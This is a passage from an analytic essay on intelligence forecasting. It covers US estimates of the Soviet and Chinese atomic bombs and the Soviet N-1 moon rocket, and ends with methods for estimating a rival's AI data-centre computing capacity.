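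The evidence of use came from Bitterfeld, a chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 an engineer from the plant told the Americans in Berlin that it had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. German chemists had used calcium during the war to turn uranium oxide into metal, and the team that did this work had since gone to Russia. By mid-January 1947 the analysts knew that the Soviets wanted 30 tons a month, distilled to a high purity. Lowenhaupt writes in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that 30 tons of calcium was enough to make 60 tons of uranium metal.

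American and British analysts looked hard for a non-nuclear explanation for the calcium. American firms made only 3 to 5 tons a year for non-nuclear purposes, but German industry had used much more, including about 5 tons a month of less pure metal for radio tubes and 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings. The quantity alone was therefore not conclusive. The analysts could rule out ordinary industrial use from the purity, because no German manufacturer had needed distilled calcium on anything like this scale. In mid-1947 a source inside the works supplied papers for three railway cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal, the town near Moscow where the German uranium team was working. A laboratory in Iowa tested samples and found them good enough for making reactor fuel.

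Steury describes the 30 tons a month as shipments, but that was the amount the Soviets had ordered. Pumps and furnaces kept failing, and Bitterfeld had made only about 112 tons of distilled calcium by the end of 1947. The order was still good evidence of what Soviet planners expected to need.

Producing 60 tons of metal a month would have used up in less than four years all the uranium the analysts thought the Soviets had. In their June 1947 report, the analysts wrote that the calcium appeared to be for two large plutonium reactors, and that Soviet ore could not support a project of that size. They concluded that the programme was going badly and had produced only enough metal for a small pilot reactor.

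The analysts had relied on the weaker figure, the estimate of Soviet uranium reserves. They treated it as an upper limit, although it counted only the deposits geologists had found. By 1946 the Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals of which Western intelligence had no direct evidence. But it did know that the Soviets had sent a former director of Czechoslovakia's uranium mines to prospect near Tashkent, which was a reason to expect the reserve figure to rise.

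Steury suggests that the analysts, who were mostly scientists, were more comfortable with geological data than with informants' reports. Lowenhaupt blames hubris, since nobody considered that Soviet engineers might be ordering calcium because they knew how much uranium they would have. He had spent years studying the calcium orders and might be expected to favor that evidence. But Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, also complained a month after the test that the ore estimates had been "predicated entirely on geologic reasoning".

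Export controls added to the analysts' confidence. In March 1948 they assumed that the controls were working and that Soviet plants were short of equipment. A government knows what it has refused to sell, but much less about what its rival can make at home or buy elsewhere. The same difficulty applies to export controls on AI chips. Lowenhaupt was unsure that the controls had slowed the Soviet programme much, and thought they had forced Soviet-bloc industry to make a wider range of its own equipment.

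The calcium and ore calculations moved closer together over time, but the forecast dates did not change. By mid-1949 the Soviets had received enough distilled calcium to make about 1,500 tons of metal, and the ore estimate allowed for a probable 850 tons and a possible 1,320 tons.

Even the lowest ore estimate allowed for a first bomb. The analysts calculated that a single large reactor needed about 100 tons of uranium to start and 250 tons a year after that. The oxide they credited the Soviets with in June 1947 would have made more than 400 tons of metal. A uranium shortage was a good reason to expect a small Soviet arsenal but not a late first bomb, so predicting the date of that bomb required other evidence. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, used the ore estimate sensibly in July 1948, after new evidence had raised the figure for Soviet reserves. In *Estimate of the Status of the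 Russian Atomic Energy Project* (Hillenkoetter, 1948), he told President Truman that the CIA now expected more Soviet bombs by 1955, up to 50 if the first came in 1950.

### The American timetable

The analysts' estimates of Soviet timing came largely from the Manhattan Project, the only completed bomb programme they could study. The first American reactor, a small pilot, started up in December 1942, and the first American bomb exploded thirty-one months later, in July 1945. In June 1947 the analysts believed that the Soviets had just reached the pilot stage. Adding thirty-one months gives January 1950, which they called the absolute lower limit for a first Soviet bomb.

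The analysts had the interval almost exactly right but the starting point wrong. According to Lowenhaupt, the first Soviet reactor started on Christmas Day 1946, and the bomb followed thirty-two months later. In February 1947 the Soviets replaced a purely theoretical purity specification for the calcium with a realistic one, because their physicists had learned what they needed from a running reactor. The analysts noticed the change but attributed it to experiments with a small mock-up.

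The template caused a larger error in the "most probable" date. Lowenhaupt's group included many engineers, who were used to working out the minimum time for a job and then adding likely delays. They took the American pace as the worst case and added more than three years for a poorer country that was short of uranium and equipment.

But the Soviets did not have to repeat everything the Americans had done. They knew a bomb would work, which nobody had known in 1942. They could read the official American account of the project, published in 1945, and they had German specialists. They also had spies inside the Manhattan Project, who saved them a year or two, according to Burr (2009), who edits the National Security Archive's nuclear documents. The CIA's analysts did not believe the spying had helped at all, and they still held this view in July 1950, months after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs,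 the most important of the spies.

The estimators also underrated graphite reactors, one of the two routes to plutonium. In a State Department note on the estimate of 1 July 1949, R. Gordon Arneson wrote that there was now definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme but not even a low-grade rumour of suitable graphite. If the Soviets were relying on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. The estimators kept mid-1950 as the earliest date because they couldn't rule out a graphite reactor and because the Soviets seemed to have finished a plant for extracting plutonium.

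The heavy-water programme was real, but the plutonium came from a graphite reactor. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, told Stalin in 1946 that his team had chosen graphite because it would be quicker, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. Observers who see a rival pursuing a slow route can infer very little about when it will have a bomb if it may also be using a faster route.

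The analysts could have used the calcium to correct this mistake too. A heavy-water reactor tolerates more impurities than a graphite one, and the Soviet specification was strict enough for graphite. Lowenhaupt thinks the analysts missed this because American engineers, having learned to make very pure uranium, had used it in both kinds of reactor, and the analysts assumed the Soviets might do the same.

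### Detecting the test

In September 1947 General Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, gave the air force the job of detecting nuclear explosions anywhere in the world. By the spring of 1949 weather planes with filter papers mounted outside were flying regular routes to catch dust drifting east from the Soviet Union.

On 3 September 1949 one of the planes flew from Japan to Alaska. According to Northrup and Rock's account of the detection, its crew exposed a filter paper for three hours at 18,000 feet, and it read 85 counts a minute, above the alert threshold of 50. The threshold had been 100 until 1 August, so this paper would not have set off an alert before then, though a second one from the same plane, which read 153, would have. It was the system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 had all had natural causes.

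The staff measured the filter paper repeatedly over the weekend. Its radioactivity faded at a rate that pointed to fresh fission products, the fragments left when atoms split. But the staff doubted their own result, because a chart left over from Friday's intelligence briefing gave 1953 as the most likely date for a bomb. That forecast was much weaker evidence than the filter paper.

By 16 September, 92 special flights had collected more than 500 radioactive samples. Radiochemists could work out when the explosion had happened because each fission product decays at its own known rate. Suppose an explosion creates equal numbers of atoms of two products, with half-lives of ten and sixty days. After *t* days, the ratio of the first to the second is

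2^(−t/10) ÷ 2^(−t/60) = 2^(−t/12).

If the chemists find half as many atoms of the first product as of the second, the explosion took place twelve days ago. When several pairs of products give the same date, the atoms must have split at about the same moment. A reactor produces these products over weeks or months, so debris from a reactor accident would give conflicting dates.

This was important because a bomb was only one possible explanation. *Report of Surveillance* (Hillenkoetter, 1949), sent to Truman on 9 September, listed three others: a volcano that had erupted north of Japan a week earlier, gas from the American plutonium works at Hanford, and waste or an accident at a Soviet plant. The chemistry ruled them out, and meteorologists worked out that the air had come from Soviet Asia in the last days of August. Plutonium that chemists later extracted from Alaskan rainwater also had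 the composition expected from an explosion. Seismic stations, which later became essential for detecting underground tests, had recorded nothing definite. But once the analysts knew roughly when to look, they found weak sound waves in the records of two listening stations and used them to fix the place and time of the explosion.

On 20 September, three days before Truman announced the test, the CIA's own estimates office issued a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The director had reported radioactive air eleven days earlier. Burr attributes the mistake to the office having lost touch with scientific intelligence. Secrecy may have contributed, since very few people had received the director's report.

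Detecting a test is different from forecasting a capability. The filters could show with near certainty that the Soviets had tested a bomb, but only after the test, and they would have caught nothing if the Soviets had built a bomb without testing it. Clean filters in the spring of 1949 were therefore no evidence that a bomb was years away. A forecast can give a government time to prepare, but it depends on stages of the work that no outsider has seen.

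A detected test gives the next forecast a firm starting point. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949), issued in October, concluded from the explosion that at least one Soviet production reactor must have been running since about October 1948.

Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the forecast had been wrong by only a few months, which was roughly true of the earliest possible date it gave. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, then read out the date it had called most probable. An official who has given two dates can later point to whichever came closer, so anyone using such an estimate should ask beforehand which date to plan for.

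### China's test site and its missing plutonium

By the early 1960s the United States could photograph sites inside China, but analysts disagreed about what the photographs showed. In a draft estimate of December 1962, most agencies expected the first Chinese test some years after 1963. The Air Force, whose estimates of Soviet missiles had been the least accurate, dissented, predicting 1963 or 1964, and was right. In 1963 U-2 photographs confirmed a reactor at Baotou in northern China. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) explains that analysts then expected China to test a plutonium bomb, as every earlier nuclear power had done.

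On 26 August 1964 the agencies completed a special estimate, the CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), based on two conflicting pieces of evidence. New photographs of Lop Nor, in the western desert, showed a 325-foot tower with a partial ring around it almost 20,000 feet across. Workers were building bunkers and instrument sites. The analysts were now convinced it was a nuclear test site and thought it could be ready in about two months.

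The evidence from Baotou seemed to rule out a test so soon. Construction was still under way there in September 1963 and had apparently finished by March 1964, so the analysts thought the reactor had started in early 1964, or in late 1963 at the earliest. They allowed at least eighteen months from the reactor's start to a finished bomb, so they put the earliest possible test in mid-1965.

The estimators admitted that it was "incongruous" to bring a test site this far without a bomb nearly ready. They considered a second reactor, perhaps begun with Soviet help before the two countries fell out, but they had photographed about half of the suitable locations and found none. They thought it very unlikely that the Soviets had supplied the material. The remaining explanation was uneven progress, and they argued that China had got ahead of itself in one part of its programme before and had fallen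 behind in others. They concluded that the test would probably come after the end of 1964.

This judgment depended partly on how likely China was to prepare its test site well before it had a bomb, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst started with a 30 percent chance that China had a second source of bomb material. Searching half the possible places and finding nothing lowers this to 18 percent. Suppose also that a country with a bomb almost ready would have its test site in this condition 90 percent of the time, and a country with no bomb until the following year only 15 percent. The photographs of Lop Nor then raise the chance of a second source from 18 to 56 percent. If China was so disorganised that the 15 percent should be 45, the photographs raise the chance to only 30 percent.

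So the case for a late test depended on the evidence that China often built things in the wrong order. One of the estimators' main examples was a plant at Lanzhou for separating uranium-235, which they described as incomplete and behind schedule but which was actually producing the uranium for the bomb.

Over the next few weeks the forecast weakened. In September the Soviet ambassador in Washington said that China could test at almost any time. CIA analysts replied that the weight of evidence still favoured a date after 1964, unless China had a reactor they hadn't found. Then they looked again at the Baotou photographs and saw that the reactor had an adequate power supply by March 1963. On 15 October, in *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, Chamberlain (1964) withdrew the August judgment and advised that a test could come at any time. He still ruled out Lanzhou. China exploded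 its bomb the next day, and the debris showed that the explosive was uranium-235.

In *The Chinese Test*, Hughes (1964) explained the surprise to the secretary of state two weeks later. The Lanzhou plant had no electric power when an aircraft photographed it in 1959. By September 1963 it looked complete from the outside, but analysts had judged that it was not running, and Hughes still thought their reasons were fair. Most experts also believed that a plant with one main building could not enrich uranium far enough for a bomb. The photographs suggested that the Chinese had planned a second building, but nobody had seen one. The analysts had pictures of the right plant and misjudged what it could do, so wider coverage would not have helped.

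### When two indicators conflict

In both cases, the analysts had two conflicting indicators, kept one and explained the other away. A better procedure is to assume each indicator in turn is right and write down what else would have to be true.

| If this is right | This must also be true | What an analyst could check |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet ore estimate | The Soviets are ordering far more pure calcium than they can use | Whether orders continue; whether the calcium has another use |
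| Bitterfeld calcium | The Soviets have ore that the old surveys missed, or can work poor ore | Prospecting, new mines, ore shipments |
| Baotou start date | China is preparing its test site most of a year too early | Whether crews are making final preparations at the site |
| Lop Nor test site | Baotou started earlier, or China has another source | Power supplies at Baotou and Lanzhou; areas not yet photographed |

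In the Soviet case, the calcium deliveries were fairly clearly better evidence than the ore estimate. If the estimate was right, Soviet planners kept buying a scarce, difficult material with no uranium to use it on, which became harder to believe with each year of deliveries. It was easier to believe that geologists had missed some ore in a very large country that Western experts could not visit. Accepting the calcium evidence would have removed one of the analysts' main reasons for expecting long delays, though it would not have given them the date of the test.

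The Chinese case is harder, and it shows where the procedure can fail. The August estimators listed most of the possibilities but left out a working plant at Lanzhou because they considered that question closed. Such a list has to include earlier judgments that analysts have stopped examining, particularly those that depend on how a building looks from above.

An explanation can also resolve the conflict between two indicators and still be wrong. If Baotou had started in March 1963, the eighteen months would have ended in September 1964, just as Lop Nor became ready. The October revision therefore made the two indicators agree and gave roughly the right date, but it was for a plutonium bomb, which China did not have.

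What the United States should expect next depended heavily on the source of the material. Hughes went through the possibilities again after the test and found none of them very satisfactory. China's future capability was very low if the Soviets had supplied enough uranium for one or two bombs, but very high if China had an undiscovered second separation plant. By 24 November the Defense Intelligence Agency had concluded that the uranium came from Lanzhou.

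## Forecasting one large project: the Soviet moon rocket

A rocket big enough to carry people to the moon needs launch pads, towers and an assembly hall that take years to build in the open. American analysts could therefore follow the Soviet moon rocket from the first workers' barracks in 1963 to an explosion on the pad in 1969. They judged correctly that it would probably not beat Apollo, the American moon-landing programme. They were less accurate about the rocket's purpose, how the Soviets would use it and whether it worked.

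The Soviet Union announced its successful flights but hid its plans, many of its failures and its moon landing programme. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret at Complex J* (2004), the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* said after Apollo 11 landed in July 1969 that the United States had won a race with itself. Western journalists repeated the claim for almost twenty years, until the Soviet government admitted in 1989 that it had tried to land a man on the moon.

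### A forecast before there was a programme

In April 1961, a month before President Kennedy committed the United States to a landing, the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could land people on the moon by about 1969 at the earliest. The Soviets had no landing programme, so the agencies had no evidence of one. According to The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs*, they assumed the Soviets were planning a landing because a landing was an obvious goal. Two years later Sherman Kent's estimates board still had no evidence, but it thought the chances were better than even that the Soviets would try to land before the Americans or in close competition with them.

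In July 1963 Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, told the British astronomer Bernard Lovell that the Soviet Union had rejected a manned Moon landing for the time being. Lovell passed this on to NASA, and newspapers began to ask whether NASA had a rival in the race to the Moon. Keldysh was telling the truth, but American analysts had no way to know that. His remark was weak evidence, because a government with a secret landing programme would have had good reason to say the same thing. The board had little more evidence for its better-than-even odds.

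The qualifier "for the time being" mattered, because on 3 August 1964 the Soviet leadership secretly ordered a landing for 1967 or 1968. A new decision can make a true statement about intentions outdated in a day, without any change that a satellite could photograph.

### From barracks to a launch date

*Moon in the Crosshairs* (Day and Siddiqi, 2003) compares the CIA's reports with Soviet records. In the summer of 1963 satellites photographed H-shaped barracks at the Tyuratam test range, and concrete plants followed. Soviet builders normally housed their workforce first, so the barracks showed that a large project was coming but not what it was. The location was more informative, because the site was close to the pad that had launched Yuri Gagarin, the first man in space. Workers had also cut rough tracks towards that pad, which shortened the journey from 19 kilometres to four. Analysts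 inferred that people would have to move quickly between the two sites, and that the new one was probably for manned flight.

By April 1964 two enormous buildings were under construction, and photo-interpreters named the site Complex J. In September they saw workers digging a huge pit for a launch pad. When CIA analysts asked that autumn how the site compared with intercontinental missile silos, the interpreters replied that the pit was far larger than any silo excavation and did not resemble one.

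In October 1965 the CIA used the photographs to estimate when the rocket could first be launched. Analysts dated each stage of the work from successive satellite passes and projected the rest from what they knew of Soviet construction. They expected the first pad to be ready by about the end of September 1966 and allowed roughly four more months before a launch, which made January 1967 the earliest likely date. The first launch came in February 1969, twenty-five months after that estimate.

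This method gives a useful earliest date, because a rocket can't fly before its pad exists, but it is a poor guide to the likely date because it assumes the money and the rockets will arrive on time. In 1964 the Soviet defence ministry cut that year's budget for the launch area from 11 million roubles to 7 million. Sergei Korolev, the rocket's chief designer, warned in May that construction would stop within days. Funding recovered after the August order, but in the mid-1960s the factories built one and a half rockets in a year when the plan called for four.

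On 11 December 1967 a satellite photographed the rocket, which the Soviets called the N-1, on its pad. Analysts guessed correctly that it was a full-size mock-up for checking the equipment. The timing was lucky, since crews took the mock-up back indoors the next day. The CIA used satellite photographs to estimate the rocket's height at 102.1 metres, 3 percent less than the actual 105.3 metres.

The agencies knew the rocket's height but not how much it could lift. In June 1969 they estimated that the N-1 could put about 300,000 pounds (136 tonnes) into Earth orbit. Soviet engineers had redesigned it to lift 95 tonnes, so the estimate was more than 40 percent too high. The Space Review's *Peeking behind the iron curtain* quotes an admission in the 1971 estimate that all figures for the rocket's capabilities came from photographs and assumptions about its fuel and engines.

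### What the programme might cost

The analysts of October 1965 also wanted to know how much the Soviet Union was spending. They measured the buildings, priced them from a 1959 Soviet document on construction costs, and converted the total into dollars. They concluded that Complex J would cost $300 to 360 million, or 70 to 85 percent as much as Launch Complex 39, NASA's equivalent site. The American site accounted for slightly more than 2 percent of Apollo's $20 billion. Assuming that Complex J made up 2 to 3 percent of its own programme, they calculated

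programme cost = site cost ÷ site's share of the programme.

The results range from $10 billion ($300 million ÷ 0.03) to $18 billion ($360 million ÷ 0.02). The analysts could check the site cost against photographs, but they had taken the site's share of the total from a single foreign example, and the result depends heavily on that share.

| Assumed share | Programme cost if the site cost $300 million | Programme cost if the site cost $360 million |
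|---|---|---|
| 1% | $30 billion | $36 billion |
| 2% | $15 billion | $18 billion |
| 3% | $10 billion | $12 billion |
| 5% | $6 billion | $7.2 billion |
| 10% | $3 billion | $3.6 billion |

There were two reasons to expect the launch site's share of the programme's cost to be above 3 percent. The Soviets welded and assembled the N-1's stages at Complex J, work that Apollo's contractors did elsewhere, which would raise the site's cost. They also skipped some of the most expensive ground tests, which would lower the cost of the whole programme.

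The analysts wrote that the size of the site suggested a programme "comparable in size to the US Apollo program". The estimate of $10 to 18 billion does not independently support that comparison. If the site accounted for the same share of programme costs as in Apollo, a site costing 70 to 85 percent as much as NASA's implies a programme costing 70 to 85 percent as much as Apollo, or $14 to 17 billion. The calculation also shows only what a finished programme might cost, not whether the Soviet government had agreed to pay for one.

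### What slow construction could show

Sayre Stevens, who analysed Soviet space systems for the CIA, noticed that the Soviets were building Complex J more slowly than their other launch sites and much too slowly for a race. In 1964 he concluded that they would not be ready to land on the moon by the end of 1969 and probably weren't trying to, since a space station better explained the rocket.

He was right about the timing, because a late pad delays the launch whatever the reason. But slow work can have many causes, and most of them have nothing to do with the project's purpose. When construction began, the N-1 was a general-purpose rocket with no approved lunar mission, and a space station was one of its main proposed uses. The order of August 1964 changed the rocket's purpose but not what workers were building.

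The Soviets then kept building slowly because their leaders disagreed and money was short. Rival designers promoted their own engines and rockets. In January 1965 the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told air force officials that the country could not afford giant rockets and flights to the moon.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an analyst thinks a project is equally likely to be aimed at a moon landing or a space station. A station project would go slowly 80 percent of the time, and a well-funded moon project 10 percent of the time. If the analyst assumes that any moon project would be well funded, slow work lowers the chance that the goal is the moon from 50 percent to 11 percent. But if there is an even chance that a moon project would be underfunded, and an underfunded one would also go slowly 80 percent of the time, the chance falls only to 36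 percent.

American analysts knew very little about these shortages and disputes. The Space Review's *The Soviet space program as seen from Washington, 1964–1968* describes a CIA report of December 1964 that lists more than a hundred researchers in Soviet space medicine, a field whose scientists published their work. The CIA report mentions Korolev once, almost in passing, and its organisation chart marks the body in charge of the whole programme as hypothetical. Stevens later thought NASA's very public planning had influenced him too much. He had looked for the same steps in the Soviet Union and doubted the programme when he couldn't find them.

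### The landing forecasts

In September 1965 James Webb, NASA's administrator, asked the CIA how likely a competing Soviet landing was. Kent drafted a reply that put the earliest date at about mid-1969, but the CIA never sent it, according to The Space Review's *Inconstant Moon*. A new panel then answered the question in two paragraphs. It could not tell whether the Soviets were pursuing a landing or a space station, but it estimated that if they were pursuing a landing, they were between zero and eighteen months behind. The first N-1 flew fifteen months after the first Saturn V, Apollo's rocket, so the estimate was about right for first launches, but it put the Soviets much too close to a landing.

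| Date of estimate | American forecast of a Soviet landing | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| April 1961 | About 1969 at the earliest | No Soviet landing programme |
| January 1965 | No date; probably not meant to beat Apollo | Soviet order of August 1964: land in 1967–68 |
| September 1965 (Kent's draft) | Mid-1969 at the earliest | The same order stood; construction was slow |
| March 1967 | 1970–71; second half of 1969 at the earliest | Soviet order of February 1967: land by December 1968 |
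| April 1968 | Second half of 1971 or, more likely, 1972; late 1970 at the earliest | No N-1 had flown |
| June 1969 | Not likely before 1972; late 1971 possible | The first N-1 had failed in February |
| August 1969 | Late 1972 or, more likely, 1973 | The second N-1 had wrecked its pad in July |

The Soviet Union never landed anyone. The fourth and last N-1 failed in November 1972.

Day and Siddiqi call the 1967 estimate surprisingly accurate about the Soviet schedule. Its earliest date matches a Soviet plan from about the same time, but that doesn't make it a good forecast, because both assumed that nothing would go wrong. Nikolai Kamanin, the air force general responsible for space matters, wrote in his diary that March that the official deadlines were far from realistic.

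The forecasts also slipped, as the missile forecasts had. In the twenty-nine months between March 1967 and August 1969, the middle of the likely period for a landing moved about thirty months later, from about the start of 1971 to about mid-1973, so the predicted landing stayed nearly four years away. This slippage did less harm than the missile error because NASA mainly needed to know whether the Soviets could land first, and each slip made that look less likely.

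### Expecting the Soviets to copy Apollo

Several technical errors came from using Apollo as a template, much as earlier analysts had used the Manhattan Project to time the Soviet bomb. In 1965 the CIA saw workers digging trenches for heavy rails that curved gently from the assembly hall towards the pads. Analysts decided that the curve "practically ruled out" moving the rocket horizontally and that a tall gantry would carry it upright, as NASA planned to do with the Saturn V. But the Soviets moved the N-1 horizontally, as they had all their earlier rockets. Korolev had wanted to assemble it upright but gave up the idea because it needed a building at least 160 metres tall. The analysts had measured the hall's main bays at 53 metres, but they didn't yet know the height of the rocket. This mistake had little effect on the forecast date.

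A missing test stand was more important. NASA fired the Saturn V's complete first stage on a giant stand before flying it, and American analysts searched for a Soviet equivalent without finding one. Stevens thought the Soviets might avoid the need for a stand by strapping together smaller rockets that already worked. NASA's booster expert told him this was impossible because so many engines firing together would interfere with each other, and Stevens largely dropped the idea.

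In fact, the Soviets could not afford a test stand. They tested the N-1's engines individually and planned to fire all thirty first-stage engines together for the first time at launch. The expert had given a good reason to expect failures, but no reason to think the Soviets would avoid the risk. If the analysts had accepted that there was no stand, they could have predicted a longer and more troubled series of flight tests.

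The agencies also got the mission plan wrong. They expected the Soviets to launch two N-1s and join their payloads in Earth orbit, because the rocket did not use the high-energy fuel of the Saturn V's upper stages. The Soviets actually planned to land a single cosmonaut using one N-1, which was less sensible than the plan the analysts had predicted. Some of Korolev's own engineers thought it was reckless. Konstantin Feoktistov objected that 90 tonnes in orbit was not enough when the Americans had calculated that they needed 120.

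This affected the CIA's forecast of August 1969. In a report on the July explosion, released by the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (2015), analysts reasoned that a landing needed two launches and therefore both pads. Because one pad was in ruins, they moved their predicted landing date to late 1972 or, more likely, 1973. The surviving pad would have been enough for the actual Soviet plan.

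### A missed launch and a visible explosion

Before a lunar flight the Soviets sent tracking ships to sea, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, followed them. The Space Review's *A taste of Armageddon (part 1)* shows that in February 1969 the NSA expected a launch around the 21st or 22nd. The first N-1 lifted off on the 21st, shut down its engines after about seventy seconds and crashed far from the pad. Because support ships were moving away, the NSA reported that day "Major Soviet Space Event Cancelled".

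The ships would have left after a failed launch too, and one NSA cable allowed for a failure very early in flight. But the rocket had not risen high enough for the American radar in Turkey to detect it, and satellite photographs showed no debris. In their estimate of June 1969, the agencies wrote that there was "no evidence that the program is experiencing major technical difficulties". This was an accurate account of their evidence, but the programme was having such difficulties. In 1971 they still described the February launch as a cancellation. Some later accounts credit British intelligence with detecting the launch. Stevens doubts this in The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 4)*, because the British would have enjoyed telling the Americans.

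The second N-1 rose a few hundred metres on 3 July, fell back and exploded. Vick and Day's *A taste of Armageddon (part 2)* reconstructs how the agencies worked out what had happened. The NSA at first saw no strong sign of a failure. Then the tracking ships left their stations, and on 5 July President Nixon's daily brief reported that a moon launch had failed on the pad or early in flight. The CIA did not yet know which type of rocket it was, but intercepted messages suggested something bigger than the Proton, the largest rocket the Soviets had used until then. A satellite photographed the range on 3 August, and interpreters who received the film in the middle of the month saw a scorched pad and a knocked-down lightning tower at Complex J, where only the N-1 was launched.

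Analysts used much the same sources in both cases. They identified the second failure because it wrecked a site that satellites photographed regularly, while the first rocket had come down in an area that nobody was monitoring.

The CIA called the July explosion the rocket's first launch attempt and expected it to delay a landing by more than a year. Kamanin wrote in his diary that night that it had set the program back another year or year and a half, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*. The next N-1 did not fly until June 1971, so both estimates were too optimistic about the rocket.

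### The intelligence in Washington

Webb could see the satellite photographs, but Congress and the press mostly had to take his word for what they showed. He said nothing in public about the Soviet rocket for two and a half years, during which Apollo's funding peaked. He spoke up in July 1967, after a fire had killed three Apollo astronauts and Congress had begun looking harder at NASA's budget. According to The Space Review's *Webb's Giant*, he told a Senate subcommittee that the Soviets were preparing a booster larger than the Saturn V. He said it would give them "the image and capability" of being ahead for several years, while NASA was losing 5,000 workers a month.

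Webb was right that a giant rocket was coming and that it would have more thrust than the Saturn V. But the N-1 could lift less into orbit, and it needed the extra thrust partly because its fuel was less energetic. Senators deciding on a budget also needed to know that, in the agencies' judgment that March, the Soviet landing programme was probably not meant to compete with Apollo. In February 1968 two CIA officials went to NASA to review Webb's testimony, but the visit had no known result. Reporters nicknamed the rocket "Webb's Giant", and some doubted that it existed.

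Stevens suspected that his superiors had protected Apollo in another way. He wrote a sceptical report on the Soviet landing programme in 1963 and revised it in 1964, but the CIA published neither version. Stevens believed that Albert Wheelon, head of the CIA's science directorate, had blocked the report because it would undercut Webb. Wheelon did not remember blocking it. He said he wouldn't have hesitated to undercut Webb, but would have wanted to be very sure of an estimate that could affect national policy.

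Wheelon also had a bureaucratic motive. In October 1963 he was fighting another CIA directorate over who could assign work to his analysts, and Stevens's analysis of the moon race became part of that fight. Stevens himself conceded that his evidence was thin, so caution alone could explain Wheelon's actions, though politics may also have played a part. If anyone did suppress the report for political reasons, the suppression had little lasting effect. In January 1965 the agencies jointly concluded that a landing ahead of Apollo was probably not a Soviet objective.

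The most disputed question is whether intelligence about the Soviet program led NASA to send Apollo 8 to the moon. In August 1968 NASA tentatively decided that its second manned Apollo flight would orbit the moon, although it had not yet flown the first. The Soviets were testing Zond, a spacecraft that could carry cosmonauts around the moon without landing. In April, U.S. intelligence agencies had estimated that such a flight was unlikely before the second half of 1968 and more likely in 1969.

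Frank Borman, who commanded Apollo 8, wrote twenty years later that his boss, Deke Slayton, had told him of a CIA warning that the Soviets planned to fly around the moon before the end of 1968. The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 3)* points out that Borman took no part in the decision to send Apollo 8 to the moon, and that Slayton's memoir attributes it entirely to Apollo's schedule. The lunar module, the craft that would land on the moon, was late and would not be ready until March 1969. George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft programme, proposed going to the moon without it so that NASA could keep testing everything else. Officials had discussed such a flight in the spring of 1968, and neither Low's diary nor NASA's official records of the decision mention the Soviets.

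Low's diary does not mention the CIA, but this proves little because the diary was unclassified and he could not have written about secret intelligence in it. However, The Space Review's *Artemis 2, Apollo 8, and the problem with history* notes that newspapers had covered Zond, and he could have mentioned those reports.

The best evidence on the other side is an October 1968 CIA memo in which Carl Duckett, Wheelon's successor, wrote that the likely Apollo 8 flight was "a result of the direct intelligence support" his analysts had given NASA. Unlike Borman, Duckett was writing at the time, but he was listing his own staff's achievements and could not have known everything NASA's managers considered. NASA's *50 years ago, on the way to the Moon…* takes a middle position, that Soviet test missions "likely played a role".

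NASA needed a new plan in August because the lunar module was late, and the evidence that this delay drove the decision is much stronger than the evidence that Soviet flights did. The Soviet flights may have made managers more willing to accept the risk. Webb withheld final approval until after Apollo 7, the first manned Apollo flight, in October. By then Zond 5 had flown around the moon and returned to Earth, so it could have influenced the final approval, though it came too late to inspire the proposal.

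## Estimating a rival's AI computing capacity

A large AI data centre takes a year or more to build, covers a lot of ground and needs an electrical substation, so an observer with satellite photographs can follow its construction much as American analysts followed the Soviet moon-rocket site. The chips are harder to judge because they sit indoors, and two buildings that look alike and use the same amount of electricity can differ severalfold in computing power.

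Analysts estimate capacity in two ways. They can find data centers, estimate the electricity each one uses and calculate how many chips that would run, or they can count the chips that factories have made and buyers have imported, legally or not. Measuring data centers gives locations and dates but misses undiscovered sites. Counting chips can cover a whole country, though it seldom shows where the chips are. With either method, analysts usually express the result in *H100-equivalents* (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance.

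### From a cleared field to a number of chips

*Methodology*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes data on AI, explains how to measure buildings. The institute's staff start with news reports, company announcements, commercial databases and social media posts. These often give only a city or county. When the staff read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, found some likely buildings and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. American analysts identified Soviet missile complexes in much the same way in 1961, by comparing them with pads at the test range.

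Cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a substation around a big pale building with a flat roof together suggest that it is a data centre rather than a warehouse. These signs vary by country. In China, for example, a substation is often in its own building.

Permits can provide details that photographs don't show. In the United States, a company normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application may list their number and size, the planned buildings and the owner. Generator capacity roughly indicates a site's peak power, but it increasingly underestimates it at the largest sites. Epoch AI therefore compares as many sources as it can find. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

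Where no document gives the power, analysts estimate it from the cooling. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. Epoch AI's staff identify the type of equipment, count and measure the fans, and estimate the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Then

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

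*IT power* is the electricity that goes to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources such as lighting. The next step is

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the server).

For non-Nvidia chips, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74 to account for server overhead. A chip rated at 1,000 watts then needs 1,740 watts, so 100 MW would run about 57,000 of them.

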